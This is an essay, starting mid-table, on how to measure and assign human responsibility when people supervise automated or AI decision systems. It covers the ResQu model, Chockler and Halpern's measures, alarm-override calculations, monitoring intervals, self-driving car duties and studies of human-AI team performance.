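|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The joint d′ measures how well student and machine did together. The shares came out in the order the model predicts, and in three of the four pairings they were within 13 points of the prediction. The exception was a weak user with a strong machine, the pairing that matters most for the argument about reliable machines. These students had a share almost four times as large as it should have been. As a result, they reached a d′ of only 2.0 with the machine, while the machine alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the lights.

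The gap between 12% and 46% reflects a modest difference in behavior, because the share rises steeply with the number of overrides. The ideal inspector would override the machine on 15 parts in a thousand, which is less than one of the 50 parts that counted. Judging from the cut-offs that students used when Douer and Meyer repeated this pairing, the students overrode it on about five parts in 50, and roughly three of those five overrides would have been mistakes. The difference of about four parts in 50 was still enough to leave the pair worse off than the machine alone.

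Douer and Meyer attribute the meddling to overconfidence. Earlier experiments of this type also found that people overrate their own judgement, especially when it is poor. The students knew which machine was better, rating the strong one 5.4 out of 7 for its ability to sort parts and the weak one 3.9, but they didn't move their cut-offs far enough.

### When the machine is more cautious than its user

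In the second experiment, 30 other students all judged the harder rectangles (d′ = 1), and both machines had a d′ of 2.3. One machine used a β of 1, which suited the students' payoffs. The other used a β of 0.03, so it caught 99.6% of defective parts but also flagged 65% of the good ones. About four in five of its lights were red, and only half of the red lights marked defective parts.

The cautious machine was far better than a student at telling parts apart. But under the experiment's scoring, a student would earn about 215 points per thousand parts by always obeying it and about 256 by using only her own eyes.

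The model predicts a share of 73% with the cautious machine and 12% with the other, and the students' actual shares were 85% and 43%. The 43% is close to the 46% that other students had in the first experiment.

With the cautious machine, the students handled red lights almost perfectly but made a mistake with green ones. A green light from this machine was right 99% of the time, and the best policy was to accept every green-lit part, whatever it looked like. Instead, the students rejected any that looked moderately tall, which meant throwing away about one in seven green-lit parts, nearly all of them good. Their joint d′ was 1.0, no better than they could have achieved alone, although 1.4 was possible.

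Across both experiments, the average shares in the six conditions correlate with the predictions at 0.98, but a correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. When the predicted share fell by ten points, the observed share fell by about six. The model predicts well which users will rely more on their machines, but it poorly predicts how much a weak user will rely on a strong machine.

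### How responsible the students felt

After using each machine, the students answered a questionnaire on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Douer and Meyer averaged three of the answers into a score for felt responsibility. With the weak machine, the accurate students scored 4.9 and the less accurate ones 4.3. With the strong machine, the scores fell to 3.9 and 2.5. In the second experiment, students scored 4.2 with the overcautious machine and 2.3 with the one that suited them. The scores closely matched the pattern of the students' actual shares, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six conditions.

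The three questions were whether the student used the machine's indications, whether she relied on them more than on her own abilities, and whether she could have done as well without them. However, none of them contains the word "responsible". The answers show that people have a fair idea of how much they relied on a machine, but not whether they would feel less guilty about an injury. Other studies have looked at that more directly.

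One question did use the word "responsible". Students rated how much they agreed that, with this machine, "a human remains responsible for the classification process". Agreement averaged 5.9 with the weak machine. With the strong one, it averaged 5.0 among the accurate students and 4.3 among the others. In the second experiment, it averaged 5.2 for the overcautious machine and 4.0 for the other. A better machine lowered this rating too, but never below the midpoint of the scale, even where the students said the machine was doing most of the work. They may have been thinking of the inspector's duties, which stay the same however good the machine is.

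Douer and Meyer also found that the students' felt-responsibility scores were influenced most by how good they thought the machine was, ahead of how much they had in fact contributed. The students rated the machine and their own responsibility on the same questionnaire in one sitting, so some of that link may come from their trying to give consistent answers.

### Coin-flippers and careful checkers

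Suppose an inspector decides on each part by tossing a coin. The lights don't help predict how the coin will land, so her share is 100%. By Douer and Meyer's definition, she is fully responsible for the output. That is right in a purely causal sense, since the machine had no influence on the output, but she has exercised no judgement.

Her colleague measures every part with callipers before she looks at the light. This week the machine makes no mistakes, so she agrees with it every time and her share is 0%. An inspector who copied the lights without glancing at the parts would also get 0%, although the careful one would have caught an error and the other would not. (So would an inspector who perversely did the opposite of what every light indicated, because her choices would be just as predictable.)

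The careful inspector's score barely improves when the machine makes mistakes. If the machine is wrong about one part in a thousand and she catches every error, her share is only about 1%, even though she may have prevented every injury the machine would have caused.

The formula also does not take into account whether a part was really defective. If a machine is wrong 5% of the time, an inspector who overrides it exactly when it is wrong has a share of 29%, and so does one who overrides it just as often but at random, because her hand slips.

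The share therefore measures statistical contribution. It doesn't measure fault or control, since the inspector with the callipers could stop any part she liked. Douer and Meyer suggest using it to judge whether a person has meaningful control over a system, because such control requires some causal responsibility. The inspector is a counterexample, at least if control includes the power to stop a machine that hasn't yet gone wrong. The share is useful to a manager deciding whether to pay someone to approve a machine's output, since a low share means that, at current performance, the person will hardly ever change anything.

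### A share of zero in a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a real workplace, an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator believes the sensor and flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk.

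An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could correctly remember whether a container was empty about nine times in ten. Even when an operator remembers that there is still milk inside, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2%. Ruining a container costs 5,040 shekels on average, so flushing in that case has an expected loss of about 11 shekels. Checking first means leaving the control room for 15 minutes to climb a ladder and look inside, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty, as it almost certainly is. The best policy is therefore to flush every time. The alert then completely determines what the operator does, so his share in the decision is zero.

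Five people at the dairy considered an imaginary case in which an operator flushed 2,000 litres of milk. The dairy's control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator in the case fully responsible, and the finance chief and the quality manager gave similar ratings. Douer and colleagues take this as an example of the unfair blame they warn about, though they call the answers anecdotal.

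The supervisor had a reason, though, because the operator could have called and asked. In the story, the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full one normally lasts about four hours. The calculation assumes the operator has only his memory, which is right nine times in ten, and a phone call would have given him much better evidence. Whether he should have called during a busy shift is debatable, but his share of zero is irrelevant to that question because it describes the general policy of obeying alerts.

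### What the model assumes

The first assumption is stable performance. Entropy describes a long run of decisions, so a user's share is meaningful only if the user, the machine and the mix of cases stay much the same throughout. Someone who is learning or getting tired has no single share, but researchers can calculate one for each period and see whether it becomes stable.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate a share for a single event. The part that injured someone passed the inspector once, with one light and one click, and a single click has no distribution. This is a serious restriction, because arguments over responsibility are usually about a single event. Douer and Meyer later proposed separate measures for single past events, one of which rates how reasonable the person's action was.

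Douer and Meyer's predictions also assume that the user and the machine have independent information, meaning that among parts of the same kind, the machine's errors are unrelated to the user's. This was true in the laboratory by design, but it is less likely in a factory where the inspector and the machine both judge parts by their height, because both will misjudge an unusually tall good part. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models such overlap by letting a person and an AI system use shared clues, and counts as the AI's contribution only what it adds to the person's own knowledge.

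The share is hard to interpret when the user's information overlaps with the machine's. If the inspector and the machine use the same clues and reach the same verdict on every part, her share is 0%, even though she would have made the same decisions without the machine. This happens because the formula counts only what is unique to the user and assigns whatever the two have in common to the machine.

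Finally, the predictions assume a rational user who knows how good she and the machine are at the task. The formula doesn't require this assumption, so it can also be applied to a careless user's choices. But the 12% in the first experiment is the share predicted for an ideal inspector, and the students were far from ideal.

### The same idea in reverse

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) uses information theory to measure how much a person contributes to text written with AI. It divides the information that the text shares with the person's input by the total information in the text. The person's contribution is high if their prompt and notes make the finished text easy to predict.

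The two measures treat unexplained variation in opposite ways. The ResQu model attributes to the user any variation that the machine's output can't explain, which is why a user who flips a coin scores 100%. The measure for writing attributes to the AI any variation that the person's input can't explain, so the person's score falls if the AI model picks its words partly at random. Neither rule is wrong, but readers can't tell from a percentage alone which one was used.

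Mathematicians face a similar problem when they have to disclose how much of a proof came from AI. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) advises against giving a percentage, because the number has no stable meaning unless its author specifies what it measures, and because the contributions depend on one another. For example, a person may restate a problem in a way that allows an AI system to prove a lemma, which then allows the person to finish the proof. The paper prefers a description of what the person and the AI system each did. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that even a better record of who did what is evidence about accountability, but can't determine who is responsible when a judgement that AI helped to shape does harm.

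### Asking what would have happened otherwise

An older measure, from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), assesses a person's responsibility for a single event. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed for her action to make the difference.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of his six supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides, so N is zero and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so N is five and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

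N is zero for the inspector who accepts a defective part after the machine shows a green light. The part wouldn't have gone out if she had rejected it, so her degree of responsibility is 1, even if her share over all the parts she handles is close to zero. If she follows the lights, the green light also has a degree of 1, because a red one would have led her to reject the part. If a second inspector had to approve the part too, his degree is also 1. These degrees, like blame, don't have to add up to 100%.

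Douer and Meyer rejected this measure because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over all possible cases. They also object that people and machines, unlike voters, rarely act as straightforward substitutes for each other. These are good reasons for a designer to prefer the ResQu model, but someone investigating an accident has one known outcome and doesn't need an average.

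Chockler and Halpern compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted differently. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) compare it with what would have happened if the person or robot had acted as people would normally expect. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, they work out how many safe movements she has left and how many she would have had if the robot had moved as expected. If the robot removed 30% of the movements she would have had, its responsibility for her path is 0.3. This is closer to a measure of control than the ResQu share, because it counts the options people have, including the ones they don't take. But the result depends on what counts as expected, and the measure fails when two robots each block the pedestrian completely.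 Taking either one away would leave her just as stuck, so each scores zero.

In one study, people's judgements of a human's responsibility mostly followed what would have happened otherwise, while their judgements of an AI's followed its contribution. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. At one point in each journey, the human had to decide who would drive the rest of the way. The average judgements of the human correlated at 0.83 with a model that combined how likely the other decision had been with whether it would have got them there on time, and at 0.38 with the time the human spent driving. For the AI, time at the wheel predicted the judgements best, with a correlation of 0.96.

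That suggests that people judge humans by their alternatives and machines by their contribution, but the evidence is weak. In matched pairs of journeys that differed only in whether the other decision would have worked, the human's rating changed by about 6 points out of 100, and the margin of error just included zero. Individuals also varied considerably, and for 21 of the 50 people, time at the wheel best predicted their judgment of the human too.

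Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for blame, which takes account of what the person knew. It averages her degree of responsibility over all the situations that she thought possible when she acted. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of the rifles, nobody knows which, is loaded with live bullets. The man holding that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. (They add that what the person should have known may matter more than what she did know.)

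On this measure, an inspector who accepts a green-lit part has a degree of blame of about 0.09 for letting a defective part out, because about 9% of such parts are defective. If green lights were right 99% of the time, it would be 0.01. So this number also shrinks as the machine gets better, because she has less reason to expect harm and not because her share in the decision is smaller. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out her intentions and the other things she could have done. She could reduce her degree of blame to zero by rejecting every part, and the calculation would not count the good parts she scrapped.

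## When is it reasonable not to intervene?

A sensible rule for intervening has to take into account how bad and how likely each kind of mistake is, whether scrapping a good part or missing a defect. Decision theory supplies such a rule. The user first combines the machine's output with her own evidence to work out how likely the output is to be right. She then compares the expected value (the average result over many similar cases) of letting the output stand with that of overriding it, and intervenes only if overriding has the higher expected value.

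Douer and Meyer apply this rule to single past events in the 2023 paper that begins with the UBS trading losses. Their worked example is abstract, so picture a bank employee who reviews suspicious payments, one in five of which is fraudulent. Software raises an alarm on the payments it classes as frauds. She can let the alarm stand, which blocks the payment, or override it and let the payment through. Blocking a fraud earns 10 points, and so does passing an honest payment. Blocking an honest payment costs 10 points and passing a fraud costs 20. (The paper once misprints the last figure as plus 20, which would make it better to miss a fraud than to stop one.)

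### From the alarm to the decision

The software has a d′ of 2.0 and the employee has a d′ of 1.5, so the software distinguishes frauds from honest payments somewhat better than she does. Its threshold suits the payoffs, and it raises an alarm on 69% of frauds and 7% of honest payments.

Bayes' theorem gives the effect of each piece of evidence on the odds of fraud:

odds afterwards = odds before × (how common the evidence is among frauds ÷ how common it is among honest payments)

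Before the alarm, the odds of fraud are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An alarm is about 10.2 times as common among frauds as among honest payments, so it raises the odds to 2.55, a probability of 72%.

The employee also has her own impression of the payment, scored on a scale where honest payments average 0 and frauds average 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. This payment scores −1.5, so it looks much more innocent than a typical honest one. Such a score is about 29 times as common among honest payments as among frauds. Dividing the 2.55 odds of fraud by 29 gives odds of 0.087, or a probability of 8%.

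The two options then have these expected values:

- Block the payment: 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4 points
- Override the alarm: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 points

She overrides the alarm, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. She was wrong, but she made the best choice given what she knew. About 8% of such choices turn out to be wrong.

### Rating a single choice

Douer and Meyer turn the comparison into a score for how reasonable an action was. They assume that people choose an action more often the better it is, following a standard formula from economics, and they divide the probability of the action taken by the probability of the best action. That simplifies to

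reasonableness = e^(expected value of the action taken − expected value of the best action)

The best action always scores 1. The employee's override therefore scores 100%, and blocking the payment would have scored e^−16, which is practically zero.

A companion measure estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from her. The estimated chance of fraud is 72% based on the alarm alone, 1% based on her reading alone, and 8% based on both. The combined figure is much closer to hers than to the software's, and Douer and Meyer's distance measure puts her contribution at 79%. So she was not at fault, even though she supplied most of the information for a decision that let a fraud through.

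The reasonableness score has two weaknesses as a guide to blame. One is that it depends on the units used for payoffs. An action worth one point less than the best action gets a score of 37%. If the bank counted in units ten times as large, the same action would score 90%, and in units a tenth as large it would score close to 0%. Douer and Meyer notice that nearly all their scores are close to 0% or 100% and attribute this to the exponential formula, but the size of the payoffs matters as well, so the number of points lost is more informative than the score.

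The other weakness is that the payoffs are the values the user herself attaches to the outcomes. Douer and Meyer mention that bank staff who handle fraud alerts worry about their standing with their supervisors. An employee who cared only about that could pass an obviously suspicious payment and score 100%. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Technology-Assisted Care in Neurodegenerative Disease* (Schmitz-Luhn and Chandler, 2022) describes the opposite pressure on doctors, who may follow an algorithm against their better judgement because harm is easier to justify if they followed the recommendation than if they departed from it. Deferring may then be prudent for the doctor but bad for the patient. A calculation meant to judge blame should use the payoffs that the user ought to have cared about.

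### When a false alarm should stand

In the opposite case, which is more important for the argument about reliable machines, the alarm is false, the employee does not override it, and the bank blocks an honest customer's payment. Was the employee at fault?

Let p be the probability of fraud once she has taken everything into account. Blocking has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p), and overriding has −20p + 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.4, so she should override only if the chance of fraud is below 40%, or odds below two to three.

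The alarm alone puts the odds at 2.55. To bring them down to 0.667, her own reading has to multiply them by 0.261 or less. With a d′ of 1.5, a reading of x multiplies the odds by e^(1.5x − 1.125). Solving for x:

1.5x − 1.125 = ln 0.261 = −1.342

x = −0.145

So she should override the software only if the payment looks a little more innocent than the average honest one. About 44% of honest payments do, so an ideal user overrides about 44% of the software's false alarms and lets the other 56% stand.

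Consider a payment with a reading of exactly 0, as ordinary as an honest payment can be. With the alarm, its chance of being a fraud is 45%. The alarm is more likely to be false than true, and she should still block the payment, because passing a fraud is so costly. Blocking loses 0.9 points on average and overriding loses 3.6. (Overriding would get a reasonableness score of only 7%, which seems harsh for someone who misjudged a probability by a few percentage points.)

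Now the bank buys better software with a d′ of 3.0. The employee, the payments and the payoffs stay the same. The new software flags 88% of frauds and 3.4% of honest payments, so an alarm is 26 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. An alarm therefore raises the odds of fraud to 6.5, and she should override it only if her reading multiplies those odds by 0.103 or less. The same equation, with ln 0.103 on the right, gives x = −0.77.

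| | Software with d′ = 2.0 | Software with d′ = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alarm is right | 72% | 87% |
| Override only if her own reading is below | −0.145 | −0.77 |
| False alarms that an ideal user catches | 44% | 22% |
| True alarms that she overrides by mistake | 5% | 1% |
| False alarms that she lets stand, per 10,000 payments | 304 | 211 |

Suppose an honest payment gets a reading of −0.5. The chance that it is fraudulent is 28% after an alarm from the old software, so she should let it through, but 50% after an alarm from the new software, so she should block it. If she blocks it in both cases, she makes a mistake only in the first, even though the payment and her impression of it are the same.

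The effect of better software illustrates the justification route. The share of false alarms that a careful user lets stand rises from 56% to 78%, and the share of frauds missed by the software that an ideal user catches falls from about 26% to about 10%. Fewer errors get through in total, but those that do are more likely to be ones that a careful person would also have let through.

The bank can solve the equations once and turn the answer into guidance, such as "override only if the payment looks more ordinary than most honest ones", so employees don't have to solve them for each payment. Like the ResQu predictions, the result assumes that the employee and the software rely on unrelated clues.

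### The conditions

In practice users rarely know all these figures. But the calculation shows what has to be true for a user who could have intervened to be right to let an output stand:

1. She has good grounds for thinking the machine reliable on this kind of case. Schmitz-Luhn and Chandler hold that even when it is reasonable to use a medical decision-support system in general, a clinician still has to judge each recommendation by the system's error rates in that type of case and by how well it fits the patient. Physics supplies an example of how this condition can fail. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The exception asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. A physicist with another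 problem of that sort can't rely on the 98%.

2. Her own evidence is not strong enough to outweigh the output. On one of the physics problems, which concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker agents used formulas from a paper about five dimensions without changing them. A physicist who knew that paper and saw those formulas would have had a decisive reason to reject the answer, however good the agent's record.

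3. Looking further would cost more than it could be expected to save. Suppose the bank employee has to open the customer's file to form her own impression. Over 10,000 payments with the old software, opening the file after every alarm would let her rescue 241 honest payments, at 20 points each, and would lead her to release 69 frauds by mistake, at 30 points each. That is a gain of about 1.4 points per alarm. With the new software the gain is about 0.3. If opening a file takes a point's worth of her time, she should do it with the old software and not with the new. The condition fails when a check is cheap and a lot depends on the answer. In the physics test, a run with a second strong agent, Claude Opus 5.5, cost about $5 per problem. Someone about to build months of work on one agent's result has little excuse for not paying that.

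4. The output reflects the costs that she ought to weigh. Suppose the payment is the deposit on a customer's house and blocking it by mistake would cost 40 points. The employee should now override unless the chance of fraud is above 62.5%. With the old software, that means overriding 68% of false alarms instead of 44%. The software's threshold still assumes the ordinary cost, so she can't justify blocking the deposit by pointing out that an alarm is normally enough.

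Someone who had no time to react, or no working way to stop the machine, has an excuse even if these conditions fail, unless she caused the lack of time or control herself. German law treats drivers similarly. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, drivers in danger often decide by reflex, and prosecution is unlikely unless their own negligence created the situation. Suppose an employee has only ten seconds to check each alarm. She can plead lack of time if her manager sends her 360 alarms an hour, and the manager must then answer for the workload, but she can't if she is short of time because she ignored her alarms all morning.

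### When the user and the machine disagree

When a user and a machine disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they looked closer and consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer matched in every case. These experts were specialists who had chosen the problems and worked out the answers in advance, so they were in a much better position to judge the answers than most users are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports similar trouble in leading physics benchmarks, where expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations.

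As with the inspector and her machine, if the expert's and the agent's errors are unrelated, the more reliable of the two is right in most disagreements. If the expert is right 95% of the time and the agent 98%, the agent is right in about 71% of them. The expert's confidence in her own answer shouldn't count for much, because she would have been just as confident in the solutions that turned out to contain errors.

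She shouldn't simply give in either, because she would then be wrong in more than a quarter of the disagreements. Chandra and colleagues looked again before deciding, a step the bank example leaves out. Their problems have exact numerical answers that are hard to guess, so if two independent workings match, they are very likely to be right. A mismatch is a good reason to spend an hour looking for the error, which a physicist can usually do but someone supervising a vehicle usually can't.

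Without web access, Astra failed three more problems in the test, and it wrongly rejected two of those as impossible to solve. An expert who has a valid solution to such a problem doesn't need to compare track records, because her solution proves that the problem can be solved. If she only feels that the answer is too large, she should usually trust the agent's record until she has checked.

### How often to check

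Many users supervise a machine that runs for days, and they have to decide how often to check it. Researchers who study human error call it "complacency" when someone monitors a machine too little because she trusts it. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that we can't call someone complacent until we have worked out how often she should have looked. If the system rarely fails and she has other work to do, the best policy may be to look rarely, and she will miss some failures even if she follows that policy perfectly. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they add that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

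A simple model shows how reliability affects the best interval. Suppose that a machine develops faults at a rate of λ per hour, that each fault costs k per hour until someone notices it, and that each check costs c. If the user checks every T hours, a fault lasts half that long on average before she finds it. Her costs per hour are therefore

c/T + λkT/2

and they are lowest when

T = √(2c / λk)

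Suppose a check costs $10, a fault costs $100 an hour, and the machine develops a fault once in 1,000 hours. To minimize the expected cost, the user should check about every 14 hours. If the machine becomes a hundred times as reliable, she should check a tenth as often, about every 141 hours. The average fault will then go unnoticed for nearly three days instead of seven hours. An investigator who found that nobody had looked at the machine for five days might suspect negligence, but the user could have been following the schedule with the lowest expected cost.

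In the formula, the best interval between checks depends on how harmful a fault is as well as how reliable the machine is. If a fault also became a hundred times as harmful, the best interval would go back to 14 hours. So a user can't defend rare checks solely on the grounds that the machine hardly ever fails. Under the formula, it is also never best to stop checking altogether while faults remain possible, which fits Kuflik's view that people can't give up background oversight.

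*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* puts Moray and Inagaki's demand into practice. It defines the best way for people to divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applies that standard to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

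Surprisingly, the best way to divide attention in that model doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the formula above it does. The optimum depends on which costs a model includes, so anyone who accuses an operator of checking too little, or defends her, needs to say which costs they are counting.

Both approaches treat the machine's reliability as known, but a user often learns it partly by checking. With 95% confidence, 300 checks in a row without an error would rule out an error rate above 1%, while ten would rule out only a rate above 26%. A new or newly updated machine therefore warrants more checks than the formula suggests. People tend to skip these early checks. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015, in which a team had walked back from their work beside a line with trains still running. Nothing had happened, so they assumed it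 would be safe to do the same after lunch. They later agreed that complacency had played a part, and the word seems fair here because one safe walk is almost no evidence that the next will be safe.

Periodic checks work for faults that persist until somebody notices, such as a stuck sensor. But some errors, such as those a car can make, do all their damage within a second or two, and a user can catch them only by watching all the time.

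### Is there a duty to intervene in a self-driving car?

*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) asks whether the person in a self-driving car has a duty to watch the road and take over when necessary. It assumes that such cars cause fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver, since otherwise nobody should allow them on the road. The paper accepts the duty as long as drivers can intervene effectively. If the cars reduced accidents by 15% and a watching driver could reduce deaths by another 15%, people would have a moral obligation to watch. Even then, the obligation would cover only dangers that a driver could reasonably foresee and had time to avert.

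Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that relying on drivers to intervene would still work as self-driving cars improved. Dangerous moments would be hard to predict, because a self-driving car doesn't show signs of tiredness or anger as a human driver might. Drivers might also override a car that was in no danger of crashing, and might eventually cause more accidents than they prevented. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If a self-driving car has one every 2 million kilometres, a person who travels 15,000 kilometres a year will have one about every 133 years on average. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think few people could stay alert for such a rare event, though they treat this as an empirical question.

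If people typically can't prevent these crashes, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue, it is wrong to blame them for failing to. A state that holds a driver responsible for a death through inattention makes a public claim about him, namely that he could have prevented the death and didn't. If he never had a real chance, the claim is false, and it amounts to defamation with the authority of the state behind it. They therefore regard a duty to intervene as suitable only for an interim period, while drivers can still do some good. (The duty would also prevent blind people, and many elderly or disabled people, from using the cars at all.)

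Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin still think that users of self-driving cars have some responsibility, because everyone who uses a car knowingly exposes other people to some risk. They think users should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reject holding each user personally responsible for whatever his own car does, because a man whose car hits a child did the same as millions of other users and was just unlucky.

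Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, think this kind of luck can matter morally. Nagel holds that a careless driver who kills a child deserves more blame than an equally careless driver who meets no child, but that a driver who is entirely without fault deserves none. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that hardly anyone is entirely without fault, because even the most careful driver has chosen to impose a risk. If the slightest fault were enough to make luck count, every driver's blame would depend on chance, which they find absurd.

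Their argument against blaming people for the impossible is convincing, but it counts only against a duty to watch the road constantly. Someone who happens to be looking should still act on what she sees. Suppose a passenger glances up and notices, with 20 seconds to spare, that the car is heading for a collapsed bridge. The fact that most people would have been asleep or reading doesn't excuse her. She has strong evidence of her own and the time and power to act, and this is the sort of recognisable emergency for which Kuflik wanted to keep an override.

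The same point applies during the interim period. If attentive drivers prevent 15 crashes in every 100, the duty is worth having, but nobody could have prevented many of the other 85. An investigator can't infer from the existence of the duty that the driver in a particular crash broke it. For each crash, the investigator has to apply Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's limit, that the driver must have been able to foresee the danger and react in time.

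Their worry about needless overrides also depends on what the override does. Suppose that once every 2 million kilometres the car makes an error that a passenger could spot, and that once every 20,000 kilometres she is alarmed for no reason. She will then have about 100 false alarms for each real one. By the rule at the start of this section, intervening is still reasonable if it would prevent the crash and a crash is more than 100 times as bad as a needless intervention. Braking gently on an empty road probably passes that test, but grabbing the wheel in dense traffic probably doesn't, because a needless swerve there could kill someone.

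## Does keeping a person on watch improve a reliable machine's decisions?

A duty to intervene is worth having only if the people who carry it out improve the results. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubted that drivers would still improve them as self-driving cars got better. Psychologists have studied whether human monitors help in factories and cockpits for decades, and much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

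### The jobs that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal running and a person deals with whatever goes wrong. She pointed out that a designer who automates a process because he thinks people are unreliable still leaves them the tasks he can't work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

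Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer that makes decisions "an impossible task". A company installs such a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so he can't check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why his should be good enough for that.

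Taking over is no easier. Manual skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost them. He also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone taking over in an emergency starts with almost none. And he takes over only when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had at least learned by running plants manually, but the next generation would not have.

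### When the machine's performance never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested how well 40 volunteers monitored automation in a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar experiment with 24 people in more detail. Each volunteer kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel tanks while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted out of position. Usually the software detected and corrected the drift. When it didn't, the volunteer had ten seconds to press a key.

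The software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for some volunteers, caught nine for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. The volunteers with alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose software kept a constant rate caught far fewer, and the difference grew over time. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-rate volunteers improved but didn't catch up.

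Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the unchanging software caught 14 malfunctions or nine. In this experiment, the software's consistency dulled people's attention even when its performance was mediocre. According to the 1993 paper, when volunteers had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the software's reliability. The misses therefore came from combining consistent software with other work.

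That seems more hopeful than Bainbridge's account, but these volunteers worked in half-hour sessions and had at least two malfunctions to catch every ten minutes. The experiments can't show how well someone would watch a machine that fails twice a year.

### Rescued errors and spoiled answers

The volunteers could hardly do any harm by watching, because their keys didn't work while the software was correcting a malfunction. They could only catch malfunctions it missed. Most users have more power. An inspector with a Reject button can overrule the machine's green light when it is wrong, but also when it is correct.

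Let a be the share of outputs that the machine gets right. Let c be the share of its wrong outputs that the user corrects, and s the share of its right outputs that she spoils. Together they are right this often:

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

That is higher than a, the machine's accuracy on its own, only if

c/s > a/(1 − a)

With a machine that is right 73% of the time, she has to be 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At 90% she has to be nine times as likely, and at 99% she has to be 99 times as likely. The better the machine, the more discerning its user must be to do any good, and the less practice she gets. (Unequal costs can rescue her. If correcting an error is worth 50 times what spoiling a right answer costs, a ratio of two is enough even at 99%.)

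Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

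In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI advised. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues single out used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

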